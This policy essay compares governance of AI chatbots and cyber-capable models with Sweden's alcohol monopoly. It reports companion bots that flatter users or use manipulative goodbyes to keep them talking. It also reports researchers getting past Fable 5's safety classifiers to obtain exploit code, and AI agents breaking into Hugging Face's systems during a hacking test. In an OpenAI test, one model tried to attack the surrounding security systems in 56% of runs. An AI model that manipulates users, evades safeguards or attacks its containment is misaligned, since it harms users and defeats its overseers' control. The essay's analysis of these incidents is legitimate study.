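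A public seller with no interest in profit could make the same mistake if it judged its success by whether users were pleased. Systembolaget's customer satisfaction target is reasonable for a shop, because the wine is the same whether or not customers like the service. A chatbot trained to meet such a target could do so by flattering people.

### Whether heavier use causes harm

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

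People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and socialised less with other people at the end of the trial. They also scored higher for emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use. These links remained after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting scores.

However, the researchers randomly assigned the voice and the topic but let participants choose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week would probably feel lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, even if the talking did no harm. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness and time spent with other people fell slightly over the four weeks, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

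In the trial, people randomly assigned to the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, 42% longer than those assigned to text. Yet at the same amount of daily use, they were less lonely and less dependent than the text users. This does not prove that the voice is safe, because comparing people at equal use leaves out any harm the voice does by making them talk longer. The benefits of voice also faded among people who talked the most.

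Among heavy users, conversations on impersonal topics were associated with greater dependence than conversations on topics the users chose freely. A law that covered only apps sold as companions could therefore miss people who become dependent on an ordinary assistant.

The average participant used ChatGPT for only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with professional ones such as ChatGPT, and most of their participants had never used a companion chatbot. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to companion chatbots for hours. Four of its eleven authors worked at OpenAI, which had an interest in the result, although the link they found between heavy use and loneliness is unfavorable to the company.

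Bernstein writes that heavy, long-term use increases loneliness, citing a related paper by Jason Phang and colleagues on the same trial. The trial shows only that heavy use and loneliness are correlated. Bernstein also notes that Americans aged 15 to 24 spent about 150 minutes a day with friends in person in 2003 and 35 in 2024. AI companions can explain very little of that fall, because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022.

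There is also evidence that AI companions help some users. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which talking to one relieved loneliness, apparently because people felt heard. As a counterexample, Bernstein cites a study of students who used Replika, 3% of whom said it had halted their suicidal thoughts.

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness led them to AI, using AI affected their social lives, or something else explained both.

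About 93% of those surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone else had used an AI companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have such a friendship. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026), apparently about the same survey, reports that safety at home, household finances and supportive relationships were more strongly linked to young people's wellbeing than online habits were.

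The Gallup figure counts people who have tried AI as a companion, so it does not measure heavy use. The share also depends on the question asked. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) cites a survey in which 15% of teenagers used chatbots for companionship.

The comparison with alcohol is weakest for the worst alleged harms. Families have sued Character.AI over teenagers who killed or injured themselves after using it. Bernstein distinguishes such safeguard failures from addictive design and the loss of social skills. A single conversation that encourages a suicidal person to act can be fatal, so cutting average use by a tenth might prevent few of these cases. Better safeguards within the conversation would probably prevent more.

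A company could settle much of the uncertainty about ordinary heavy use by giving randomly chosen users a lower daily limit and comparing their loneliness with other users' some months later. Researchers outside the companies can rarely run such an experiment, and AI researchers have paid little attention to the subject. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on threats to cognitive and mental health.

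### Whether average and heavy use rise together

The total consumption model holds that heavy drinking rises and falls with average drinking, which justifies inconveniencing moderate drinkers to protect heavy ones. Nobody has shown that it applies to chatbots. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, most people talked for a short time and a few for much longer, as one would expect. But the researchers had told everyone to talk for at least five minutes a day, so the trial is weak evidence of how use varies when people are left to themselves. An uneven distribution at one point in time also can't show whether heavy use rises and falls with average use.

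Heavy use of AI companions may or may not rise with average use. People often drink together and influence how much their friends drink, but they mostly talk to an AI companion alone, so light users may have little effect on heavy ones. But an app can change its design for all its users overnight. If the change makes conversations more absorbing for everyone, average and heavy use will rise together even though the users never meet.

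Usage records from before and after such a change would help decide between these possibilities. Suppose an app adds a voice feature. If the typical user goes from 10 minutes a day to 11, and the heaviest 1% go from 200 minutes to 220, use has grown by a tenth for both, as the total consumption model predicts. If the typical user stays at 10 minutes while the heaviest 1% go from 200 to 300, the feature mainly affects people who may already have a problem. A limit of three hours a day would then make more sense than a higher price for everyone.

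Bernstein proposes that companies, which hold these records, report to a regulator harmful effects and changes in how people use AI companions, such as hours spent. This reporting would be useful even to someone who rejects the rest of the proposal, because governments would otherwise have to guess which kind of limit is appropriate.

### Why design matters more than the point of sale

Even if heavy use harms people, reducing use is not a benefit in itself. Among the young people Gallup surveyed, 82% had used AI to look up information. A tax or limit on all messages would affect a student revising for an exam as well as a man who talks to an AI companion all night. Moderate drinkers also lose something when a monopoly makes alcohol harder to buy, but a public health agency can reasonably expect lower average drinking to reduce disease. It has no comparable evidence that lower average chatbot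 use would reduce harm.

Pricing could still limit the use of AI companions. Under a flat subscription, an extra hour costs the user nothing. A charge per message would discourage long sessions, but it would also give a profit-seeking company a direct reason to prolong them. A seller with no interest in volume could charge per message without that incentive, which is an argument for disinterested management.

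The bigger difference from alcohol is that an AI company can alter its product while the customer is using it. Unlike a bottle of wine, which Systembolaget can decline to advertise, a chatbot can urge the customer to keep using it and adapt the request to what the person has just told it. Removing the profit motive might therefore achieve more for AI companions than for wine, provided that the change also applies to whoever trains the model and writes its instructions.

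If a Swedish-style retail monopoly paid AI developers by the message, they would still profit from more use. The monopoly could refuse to sell products designed to keep users from leaving, and it could test for this much as De Freitas and colleagues did. But changing how developers train their models would require extending disinterested management to the developers themselves, or at least to what they earn from each conversation.

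### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI, a companion company, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 despite having many users. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company listed "a large and engaged user base" among its achievements. In the filing, the company blamed its failure to generate enough cash on high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company had made its product worse for users and was still losing a lot of money.

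Investors once valued Character.AI at more than $1 billion, according to HWSW's *A gyerekek adatain kívül mindent kiárusított a Character.AI*. The winning bid for its platform was just over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million and the number of user accounts at 21 million, or about $1.20 in cash per account. Disney bid a further $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims.

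Character.ai's collapse may be some evidence that markets and courts can restrain a harmful seller, but the bankruptcy did not take the product off the market. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* describes several lawsuits from families, and the company had already begun barring teenagers from its companions in November 2025. It did so under heavy legal and public pressure, so the decision is weak evidence that a profit-seeking company will restrict itself.

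The buyer, Smirks and Pangs, intends to keep the service running. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, reports that an investment fund owns the company and formed it only in November 2026. According to Character.AI's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), user information will move with the platform so that people can keep their characters and chat histories, but the accounts and data of under-18s will not. A Delaware court must approve the sale and scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

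The record of users' most private conversations became part of a bankrupt company's assets. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for a sale, but the standard contract for bidders in early November included none of them. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under the agreement Smirks and Pangs signed later that month, the promises about users' privacy ended when the sale closed.

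Closing Character.ai instead of selling it could also have hurt users. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer came forward. De Freitas and colleagues note that users reported something like grief when Replika removed its erotic roleplay. A publicly funded seller could keep a service going through a bad year, or close it gradually, without auctioning the chat records. But public ownership would not guarantee this, since governments also cut budgets and sell companies.

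### Other remedies for companion apps

Most proposed remedies would leave private companies in charge. Bernstein wants companies that make AI companions to prove before launch that their products have working safeguards, do not foster excessive use and do not displace human relationships. Because many companions are already on sale, Bernstein considers recall more urgent. A regulator could order a company to withdraw a product or fix it with a software update, as carmakers already do for some faults.

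American lawmakers have mostly tried narrower rules, which Bernstein reviews. They would affect a manipulative goodbye in quite different ways:

| Remedy | Example | Effect on a manipulative goodbye |
|---|---|---|
| Regular disclosure | New York bill | Reminds users that the companion is a program and feels nothing |
| Break reminders | California law | Interrupts a long session but leaves the goodbye alone |
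| Ban on manipulative features | Washington State law of March 2026 | Forbids it only for users known to be minors and on chatbots aimed at minors |
| Duty of loyalty | Virginia bill | Stops the company putting retention before users' wellbeing |
| Minimum age | GUARD Act, a federal bill | Protects minors only |
| Approval and recall | Bernstein's proposal | Lets a regulator block the product or order a fix |
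| Non-profit seller | No published proposal | Removes the seller's reason to want it, but not the supplier's |

Telling users that they are talking to an AI is easy, but it may have little effect. People in the farewell experiment knew they were talking to an AI, yet many still answered it politely, and some even reassured it. They evidently did not stay because they thought it was a person, though a reminder at the right moment might have helped.

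Critics call the stronger measures overregulation and fear that governments will hold back useful technology and tell adults how to live. Bernstein replies that a recall lasts only until the company fixes the product. Bernstein adds that more than a third of US drug applications first receive a letter asking for changes, and that most of those resubmitted are eventually approved. The proposed bans are also limited to bots that simulate relationships with children.

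This is a good answer for children, but a weaker one for approval before launch. According to the Brookings article, a drug usually takes about nine years to reach the market and a medical device about seven, while AI companies replace their models within months. The standard of proof is also a problem. A trial with 981 people could not establish whether heavy use causes loneliness, so a company could hardly prove that its product will never displace human relationships. If regulators took that test literally, they would keep almost every AI companion off the market, including those that help people.

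A ban on specific tactics avoids much of this difficulty. A regulator can check for manipulative goodbyes by running a few hundred simulated conversations per app, without first settling how chatbots affect loneliness. It can also apply the ban to every company at once, so none loses users by obeying. A non-profit seller would improve on such rules mainly where nobody can describe the harmful behaviour in advance. A company that wants longer conversations can get around a ban by finding a tactic the law does not mention, while a seller that gains nothing from them has no reason to look for one.

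## AI capabilities that a few users could turn to serious harm

Rules that make everyone drink a little less can protect heavy drinkers, and similar rules might protect people who talk to an AI companion all night. Such rules do much less to prevent harm from misuse, which depends on who gets a capability and hardly at all on how much the average customer uses it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, mentions a case from late 2025. By Anthropic's account, a group sponsored by the Chinese state used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Reducing other customers' use of the model would not have stopped the group.

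### Fewer sales compared with better checks

Suppose a million people use a model that can find and exploit software flaws, and ten of them are attackers. (All numbers here are invented.) The government raises the price until a fifth of the users quit. If attackers respond like everyone else, eight remain. But attackers are probably the most determined buyers. A criminal who hopes to extort a million dollars from a hospital will pay double for a subscription, so all ten may stay while about 200,000 honest users leave.

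Now suppose the seller keeps the price the same and checks every customer. If the check stops 95% of attackers and wrongly refuses 2% of honest users, then on average 0.5 attackers get through and about 20,000 honest people lose access. Both numbers are far lower than with the price rise.

A check that stops 95% of attackers would let through an average of 0.5 out of ten, but the chance that at least one of the ten gets through is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Such a check may not be good enough if a single attacker could shut down a power grid. Attackers can also try again, and someone with a 5% chance at each attempt and no penalty for earlier failures would more likely than not succeed by the fourteenth.

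A fall in honest use of high-risk AI is not a benefit, whereas a fall in drinking usually is. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 organisations with early access to a restricted model had used it to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws. An honest programmer who loses access may leave such flaws for an attacker to find. Wrongly refusing people therefore reduces security somewhat, as well as inconveniencing them.

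A cap on each account's use would slow down an attacker who wanted to run the model against thousands of targets at once. The benefit would come from restricting that attacker, so lower use by everyone else would add nothing.

Very little of the alcohol evidence therefore applies here. The most relevant part comes from tests of age checks in British Columbia, where government shops now do only slightly better than private sellers. Checking a birth date on an identity card is also much easier than vetting a hacker, which requires judging what the person intends to do.

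### How Anthropic and OpenAI chose their users

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to put on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. It had found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to the machine.

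Anthropic gave access to its Mythos model to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it added about 150 more, in over 15 countries, which first had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name the new organisations.

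OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes the three levels of access that OpenAI offered in June. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Approved defenders got a version that refused fewer of their requests, and a smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber for jobs such as penetration testing, in which a firm breaks into a client's systems with permission. OpenAI judged applicants on their identity, risk, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. It warned that a purchase alone did not guarantee access to the top level, and it forbade customers to resell their access. Its contract terms let it suspend a customer without a refund, at its sole discretion.

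Biology has a similar arrangement, because a model that helps design medicines might also help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a specialised model available to qualified American enterprises from April and to eligible organisations worldwide from September. Applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and keep the model within a secure group of approved users. A second programme is for scientists who need only OpenAI's ordinary models with fewer refusals. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires members to report any suspected misuse within 24 hours.

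An AI company can also judge each request, while a wine shop cannot control how a bottle is used after the sale. On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions, Mythos 5 for vetted defenders and Fable 5 for general sale. Fable 5 came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model. These safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests, but they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. Screening requests lets a company sell to people it has not vetted, as long as nobody finds a way around the screening.

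### The government takes over the list

Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using either model, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reason for the order was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

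The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners. They had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to older and weaker models, and all of them could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration thought the company had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously. But if Anthropic's test is right, the order kept a capability from Fable's users that they could already have got elsewhere.

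The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the Commerce Department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for more than 100 approved organisations, all American, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fatimah's *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the government did not disclose how it would vet organisations or on what grounds it would admit them. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6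 models only to a small group whose names it had given to officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, approved of safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

The department lifted the controls on 30 June. The EU had won access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

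### Applying for access in December

Anthropic has since replaced its invitation list with an application procedure. Its *Cyber Verification Program* now has three tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malware. They must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team Access, for organisations that test systems by attacking them, requires evidence such as professional certificates or a record of published discoveries. Anthropic and the US government jointly decide applications for the top tier, Specialized Access, which covers tests on power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks.

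Anthropic aims to answer the simplest applications in two days. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also gives reasons for refusing an organisation, such as that a government might force it to hand over its access, or that it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Members of Project Glasswing moved into the top tier without a new review for current models.

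OpenAI did something similar with its next model, GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. It limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers, with other defenders to get access later.

| Arrangement in 2026 | Who chose the users | Published criteria | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April and June | Anthropic | General: critical software, scale of a possible attack, security | None published |
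| OpenAI's programmes for cybersecurity and biology | OpenAI | General factors and principles | None published |
| Directive of 12 June | Commerce Department | Nationality | The courts |
| Partial release of 26 June | Commerce Department | None | None published |
| Anthropic's programme, December | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | Detailed lists of evidence for each tier | Apply again after seven days |

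The published criteria became much more detailed between April and December, but applicants who are refused are hardly better off. They can apply again, but the same company decides, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Systembolaget's suppliers can appeal to an outside board, although much less depends on the result.

RUSI sees good reasons for such tiers, since vetted experts may need models without the usual guardrails. But it objects to companies and governments inventing the rules case by case, and asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access.

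### What the profit motive did

One good test of a seller's motives is whether it gives up income when no law forces it to, as Gothenburg's spirits company did by closing early. Anthropic arguably passed that test in April, when it kept Mythos Preview off the general market and committed up to $100 million in free use to its partners and other defenders. It later accepted some customers' displeasure by keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to help it detect misuse. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards.

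These decisions are evidence against a simple version of premise 1, in which a company that profits from sales always sells as much as it can. A company that expects to sell AI for many years has good reason to avoid supplying a tool used in a widely known disaster.

A company can also profit from holding a product back. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a way to keep hacking tools from attackers while still making money from them, and reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. The first partners in Anthropic's Glasswing programme included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two security companies whose competitors had to wait. Once their free credits ran out, partners were to pay $25 per million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads) for input to Mythos Preview, compared with $10 for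 Fable 5, which later went on general sale.

AI companies now want customers in defensive security. OpenAI is courting them and considers these sales a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). If two companies compete for the same customers, each has a reason to approve applications quickly and interpret its own criteria generously. So far there is little sign that OpenAI or Anthropic has lowered its standards to win business. Anthropic is tightening some of its standards, and from 15 December even its lowest tier must use phishing-resistant logins. But it also widened access from about 50 hand-picked organisations in April to individuals with an ordinary paid plan and a passport in October. This change is poor evidence of motive, because a company chasing revenue would have made it and so would one that sincerely wanted to help defenders.

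### What a seller with no stake might do differently

Profit matters mainly because a company does not pay for all the damage its customers could do. In another invented example, an applicant would bring a company $50,000 a year in profit but has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being an attacker who would cause $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100,000. If the company would pay a tenth of that through lawsuits and lost business, it expects to lose $10,000 and gain $50,000, so it approves the application.

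Whether the company should approve an applicant depends on what the applicant would do with the model. If the applicant maintains hospital software and the work is worth $1 million to patients and hospitals, approval is clearly right. If another applicant's work is worth only $60,000, it does not justify the risk. The company gains the same from both and approves both.

A seller with no stake in sales would not necessarily do better. It gains nothing from approving anyone, but newspapers and politicians will blame it if an attacker gets through, so its safest course is to refuse both applicants, including the one who protects hospitals. Nobody is likely to trace a later attack on a hospital to that refusal. Taking away the profit motive removes a reason to approve too many people, but the seller would still need some duty to defenders to keep it from approving too few, much as Systembolaget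 has a target for customer satisfaction.

The events of June provide a rough test, because the Commerce Department did not earn money from each user it admitted. It shut out every foreign national, whatever their work, and when it relented it published neither its list nor its reasons. But the department was hardly neutral. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court after the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, and officials were reacting in a hurry to a possible threat. A public seller with fixed rules might behave far better. Still, the episode suggests that a gatekeeper with no income from sales will not necessarily be impartial.

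A disinterested seller would have the clear advantage of being able to admit rival security companies on equal terms. Anthropic and OpenAI sell security products themselves, so some of their applicants may be competitors. Both companies may treat such applicants fairly, but outsiders have no way to know.

### The ration book as a precedent

Sweden's old ration book involved a judgement about each buyer, and in that respect it is much closer to vetted access than today's Systembolaget is.

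| | Ration book | Anthropic's programme in December |
|---|---|---|
| What the applicant had to show | Family, income, taxes, police record | Identity, employer, security work, evidence of competence |
| Where the buyer could use it | One assigned shop | Approved accounts |
| What the seller limited | Litres per month | Types of work and, in the upper tiers, number of users |
| What the seller recorded | Each purchase | By default, what users do with the model |
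| What could end access | A drunkenness conviction, among other things | Activity that violates Anthropic's policies |

The ration book seems to have reduced heavy misuse the most. A seller of hacking tools wants the same effect, which prices and opening hours cannot produce.

The companies that issued ration books had an easier job, though, because a man with three convictions for drunkenness will quite likely get drunk again, while a careful attacker has no convictions. Anthropic asks red teams for certificates in offensive security, but these show that someone can break into computers, which a skilled criminal can also do. Some of its other requirements are better evidence of honesty, such as background checks on staff and confirmation that someone with authority over a system has agreed to each test.

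Swedish ration-book holders could also buy alcohol for their friends. AI companies can guard against this kind of sharing better because they can monitor the computers that run the model. Anthropic requires separate approval before a security firm can use the model on a client's behalf, and the client may see only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. It does not yet accept products that let a firm's customers prompt the model. But a user who obtains working attack code can still send it to anyone.

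Vetting also does not help if people can get in without it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos without passing any check on the day Anthropic announced it, and then used it regularly.

The best argument here for a single seller comes from Sweden's control areas, which stopped drinkers from shopping around for a lax company. Anthropic and OpenAI vet their users separately. If each stops 95% of attackers and their mistakes are independent, an attacker who applies to both has a 9.75% chance of getting into at least one. For the ten attackers in the earlier example, the average number who succeed rises from 0.5 to almost one. A single seller would remove the attacker's second chance, as would a shared register of refusals. A government could require private companies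 to use such a register, but one wrong entry would then shut an honest researcher out everywhere.

The ration book also raises a concern about fairness, because its restrictions fell hardest on the poor. Vetted access could similarly favour large organisations, which already have the certificates, managed devices and staff to fill in the forms. A small testing firm without an established reputation needs at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old to enter Anthropic's middle tier. Independent researchers cannot enter it. These rules may be sensible, because one-person businesses are hard to verify, but some of the people they exclude will be very good at finding flaws.

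For harm from misuse, the ration book is a better precedent than the modern shop. But it gives premise 4 little support, because its success with heavy drinkers came from judging individuals. Sweden removed private profit and introduced the book at about the same time, but the book did not require a seller without a profit motive.

### Risks that arise before any sale

Even a careful retailer deals with a model only once it is ready to sell, and some of the most serious risks come earlier. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) distinguishes attacks by malicious users from harmful actions that a model takes without being asked, and notes that the second danger exists during development too.

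During a recent test of hacking ability, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer was involved, so neither rationing nor a seller with no stake in sales could have prevented the break-in. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it improved the isolation of its systems and expanded monitoring. It held back certain larger training runs for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August.

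OpenAI then based a test on the incident. It gave models the hardest hacking tasks in a setting where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This is encouraging about Astra, but OpenAI designed the test after one known failure, and a model that passes it may still fail in some new way.

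People can also bypass the monopoly by stealing a model. Someone who copies its trained parameters can run it on their own computers, without the developer's classifiers and monitoring. Smuggling creates a similar problem for a spirits monopoly, but a stolen model, unlike a smuggled bottle, isn't used up.

A public retailer would have no say in how a developer or its government uses a model. A company can use a model internally for months before anyone else sees it. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers help the National Security Agency, an American intelligence service, use Mythos in operations against adversaries. Chatham House also points out that restricting a model just before release does not slow the development of the next one.

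A single retailer could put some pressure on developers by refusing to stock models from companies with poor security or careless testing. This would work only if the developers needed the retailer's money. The policy could also backfire, because if the retailer took six months to approve a model, only the developer could use it during that time.

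## Whether buyers can go elsewhere

A careful seller can protect only the people who buy from it. The case for an AI monopoly therefore depends on premise 5, that buyers cannot easily get the same thing from someone else. For alcohol this is only partly true. Swedes bring alcohol home from abroad, make their own and buy from smugglers. Since 2008 they have also had a legal right to order wine from shops in other European countries. Most Swedes still buy from Systembolaget, but some of their reasons would not apply to software.

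### Alcohol from outside the monopoly

Unrecorded alcohol made up about 12% of Swedish drinking in 2025, according to *Alkoholkonsumtionen 2025* (Trolldal, 2026), a preliminary report from CAN, the Swedish council for information on alcohol and drugs. In 2019 the share was 20.5%.

| Litres of pure alcohol per person over 15 | 2019 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systembolaget | 5.82 | 6.05 | 5.86 |
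| Restaurants, and weak beer from grocers | 1.32 | 1.28 | 1.3 |
| Travellers' imports | 1.04 | 0.61 | 0.6 |
| Smuggled alcohol | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.1 |
| Home production | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Online orders from other sellers | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Total | 8.98 | 8.40 | 8.2 |

Total drinking fell by about 0.8 litres per person between 2019 and 2025. Unrecorded drinking fell by the same amount, while Systembolaget's sales hardly changed. The monopoly's share of all drinking therefore rose from 65% to 72%, but Systembolaget may have done little to cause this. A CAN researcher attributed the fall in travellers' imports partly to the weak krona and the economy, according to *Decreased traveler imports of alcohol to Sweden*.

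CAN estimates unrecorded alcohol purchases by surveying about 18,000 people a year. People tend to underreport what they buy, so the researchers also ask about purchases at Systembolaget and compare the answers with its actual sales. If respondents reported only half of what the shops sold, the researchers would roughly double the reported amount of smuggled spirits. This assumes that people are about as open about smuggled vodka as about shop wine, which may be optimistic.

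The researchers also adjust for the heaviest drinkers, who answer surveys less often and get more of their alcohol from unrecorded sources. Buying outside a monopoly is therefore a bigger problem than its share of sales suggests, because the buyers are disproportionately the people the monopoly most needs to protect.

When Sweden joined the EU in 1995, buyers gained new ways around the monopoly. *Alcoholic Goods and Sweden* (Butler, 2022) explains that state companies lost their exclusive rights to import, export and wholesale alcohol and to make spirits, and kept only the retail monopoly. A government inquiry (Regeringen, 2026) mentions a rise in private imports and smuggling. The size of the rise is hard to measure because the surveys began only in 2000 and a change of method makes figures from before 2019 hard to compare with later ones.

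Systembolaget gives its customers few reasons to buy elsewhere. Konkurrensverket reports that Systembolaget has about 2,700 products in its fixed range and lists another 16,910 that customers can order. It will also import a bottle at a customer's request. These services bring in only about 4% of its sales, but they let someone buy an obscure Portuguese wine without using a foreign shop.

### Why EU law allows the monopoly

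EU countries may not normally restrict imports from one another. A country that does so to protect health must show that the restriction works and goes no further than necessary. But a separate article of the EU treaty lets state trading monopolies continue if they do not discriminate between EU nationals in how they buy and sell goods. Systembolaget's survival has depended largely on which of these rules the EU Court applies.

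On 1 January 1995, the day Sweden joined the EU, Harry Franzén sold wine without a licence. When he was prosecuted, he argued that the Swedish alcohol law broke EU law. The European Court of Justice's *Criminal proceedings against Harry Franzén* (1997) upheld the retail monopoly under the EC Treaty's article on state monopolies. A state could keep its own shops and choose their stock, as long as its rules did not put imported drinks at a disadvantage.

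According to evidence in the case, Systembolaget accepted 85 of 227 offers of Swedish drinks (37%) in the first eight months of 1996, but only 619 of 10,484 offers from other EU countries (6%). This difference does not prove bias, since foreign suppliers may have offered many products with little chance of success. The Court judged only the rules and left open whether staff had applied them unfairly in particular cases. Since 1995, Konkurrensverket has monitored how staff apply the rules, and it reports to the European Commission twice a year.

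Franzén did win on one point, import licensing. Sweden allowed only licensed producers and wholesalers to import alcohol. An application cost 25,000 kronor, and the yearly supervision fee could exceed 300,000. The Court found that these costs held back imports and that Sweden had not shown them to be necessary for public health.

The Court ruled on private imports ten years later. Customs officers in Gothenburg had confiscated Spanish wine that Klas Rosengren and several others had ordered by post. Sweden argued that its ban on such orders limited drinking and protected the young. According to the European Court of Justice's *The prohibition of the importation into Sweden of alcoholic beverages* (2007), a press release on the judgment, the Court rejected both arguments. Systembolaget would order the same wine for a customer and add a 17% margin, and nothing showed that it had ever refused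 an order for being too large. The ban therefore did more to send business to Systembolaget than to limit drinking. It also applied to adults of every age, which was more than protecting the young required.

Under the two judgments, a state may reserve the shops for itself, but it needs a separate and better justification for stopping people from buying abroad. A government that set up an AI monopoly and blocked foreign services would face a similar demand to show that the block reduced harm and did not merely protect its own seller.

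### Ordering wine from Denmark

Sweden lost a second case in 2007 and changed its law the next year. The new law let anyone aged 20 or over order alcohol from another country in the European Economic Area for personal use, if an independent carrier brought it in. Systembolaget still thought some online sellers were going beyond what the law allowed, and in 2019 it sued Winefinder, a Danish company that had a Swedish parent and sold mainly to Swedes.

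The Swedish Supreme Court (2023) ruled for Winefinder, finding that the company was not running a retail business in Sweden because it kept its wine in a Danish warehouse, had staff in Denmark and used independent carriers. Winefinder arranged the transport and bought marketing and customer service from its Swedish parent, but this did not change the outcome. A seller based in Sweden, or one with a sales agent there, would still break the law.

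The Swedish government warned as early as 1999 that such sales could become a realistic alternative to Systembolaget and make the monopoly hard to keep. But lawmakers later decided against a ban, partly because they doubted EU law would permit one. They also expected the effect on health to be small, since transport and Swedish taxes make foreign wine expensive.

The Swedish Competition Authority estimates that online orders from sellers other than the monopoly made up between 1.1% and 2.2% of Swedish drinking in every year from 2016 to 2025. The share has not risen since the Winefinder ruling in 2023. It was 2.0% that year, 1.4% in 2024 and 2.0% in 2025. Winefinder pays Swedish alcohol tax and VAT on what it sends to Sweden, so it can't offer the savings that travellers get from shopping abroad.

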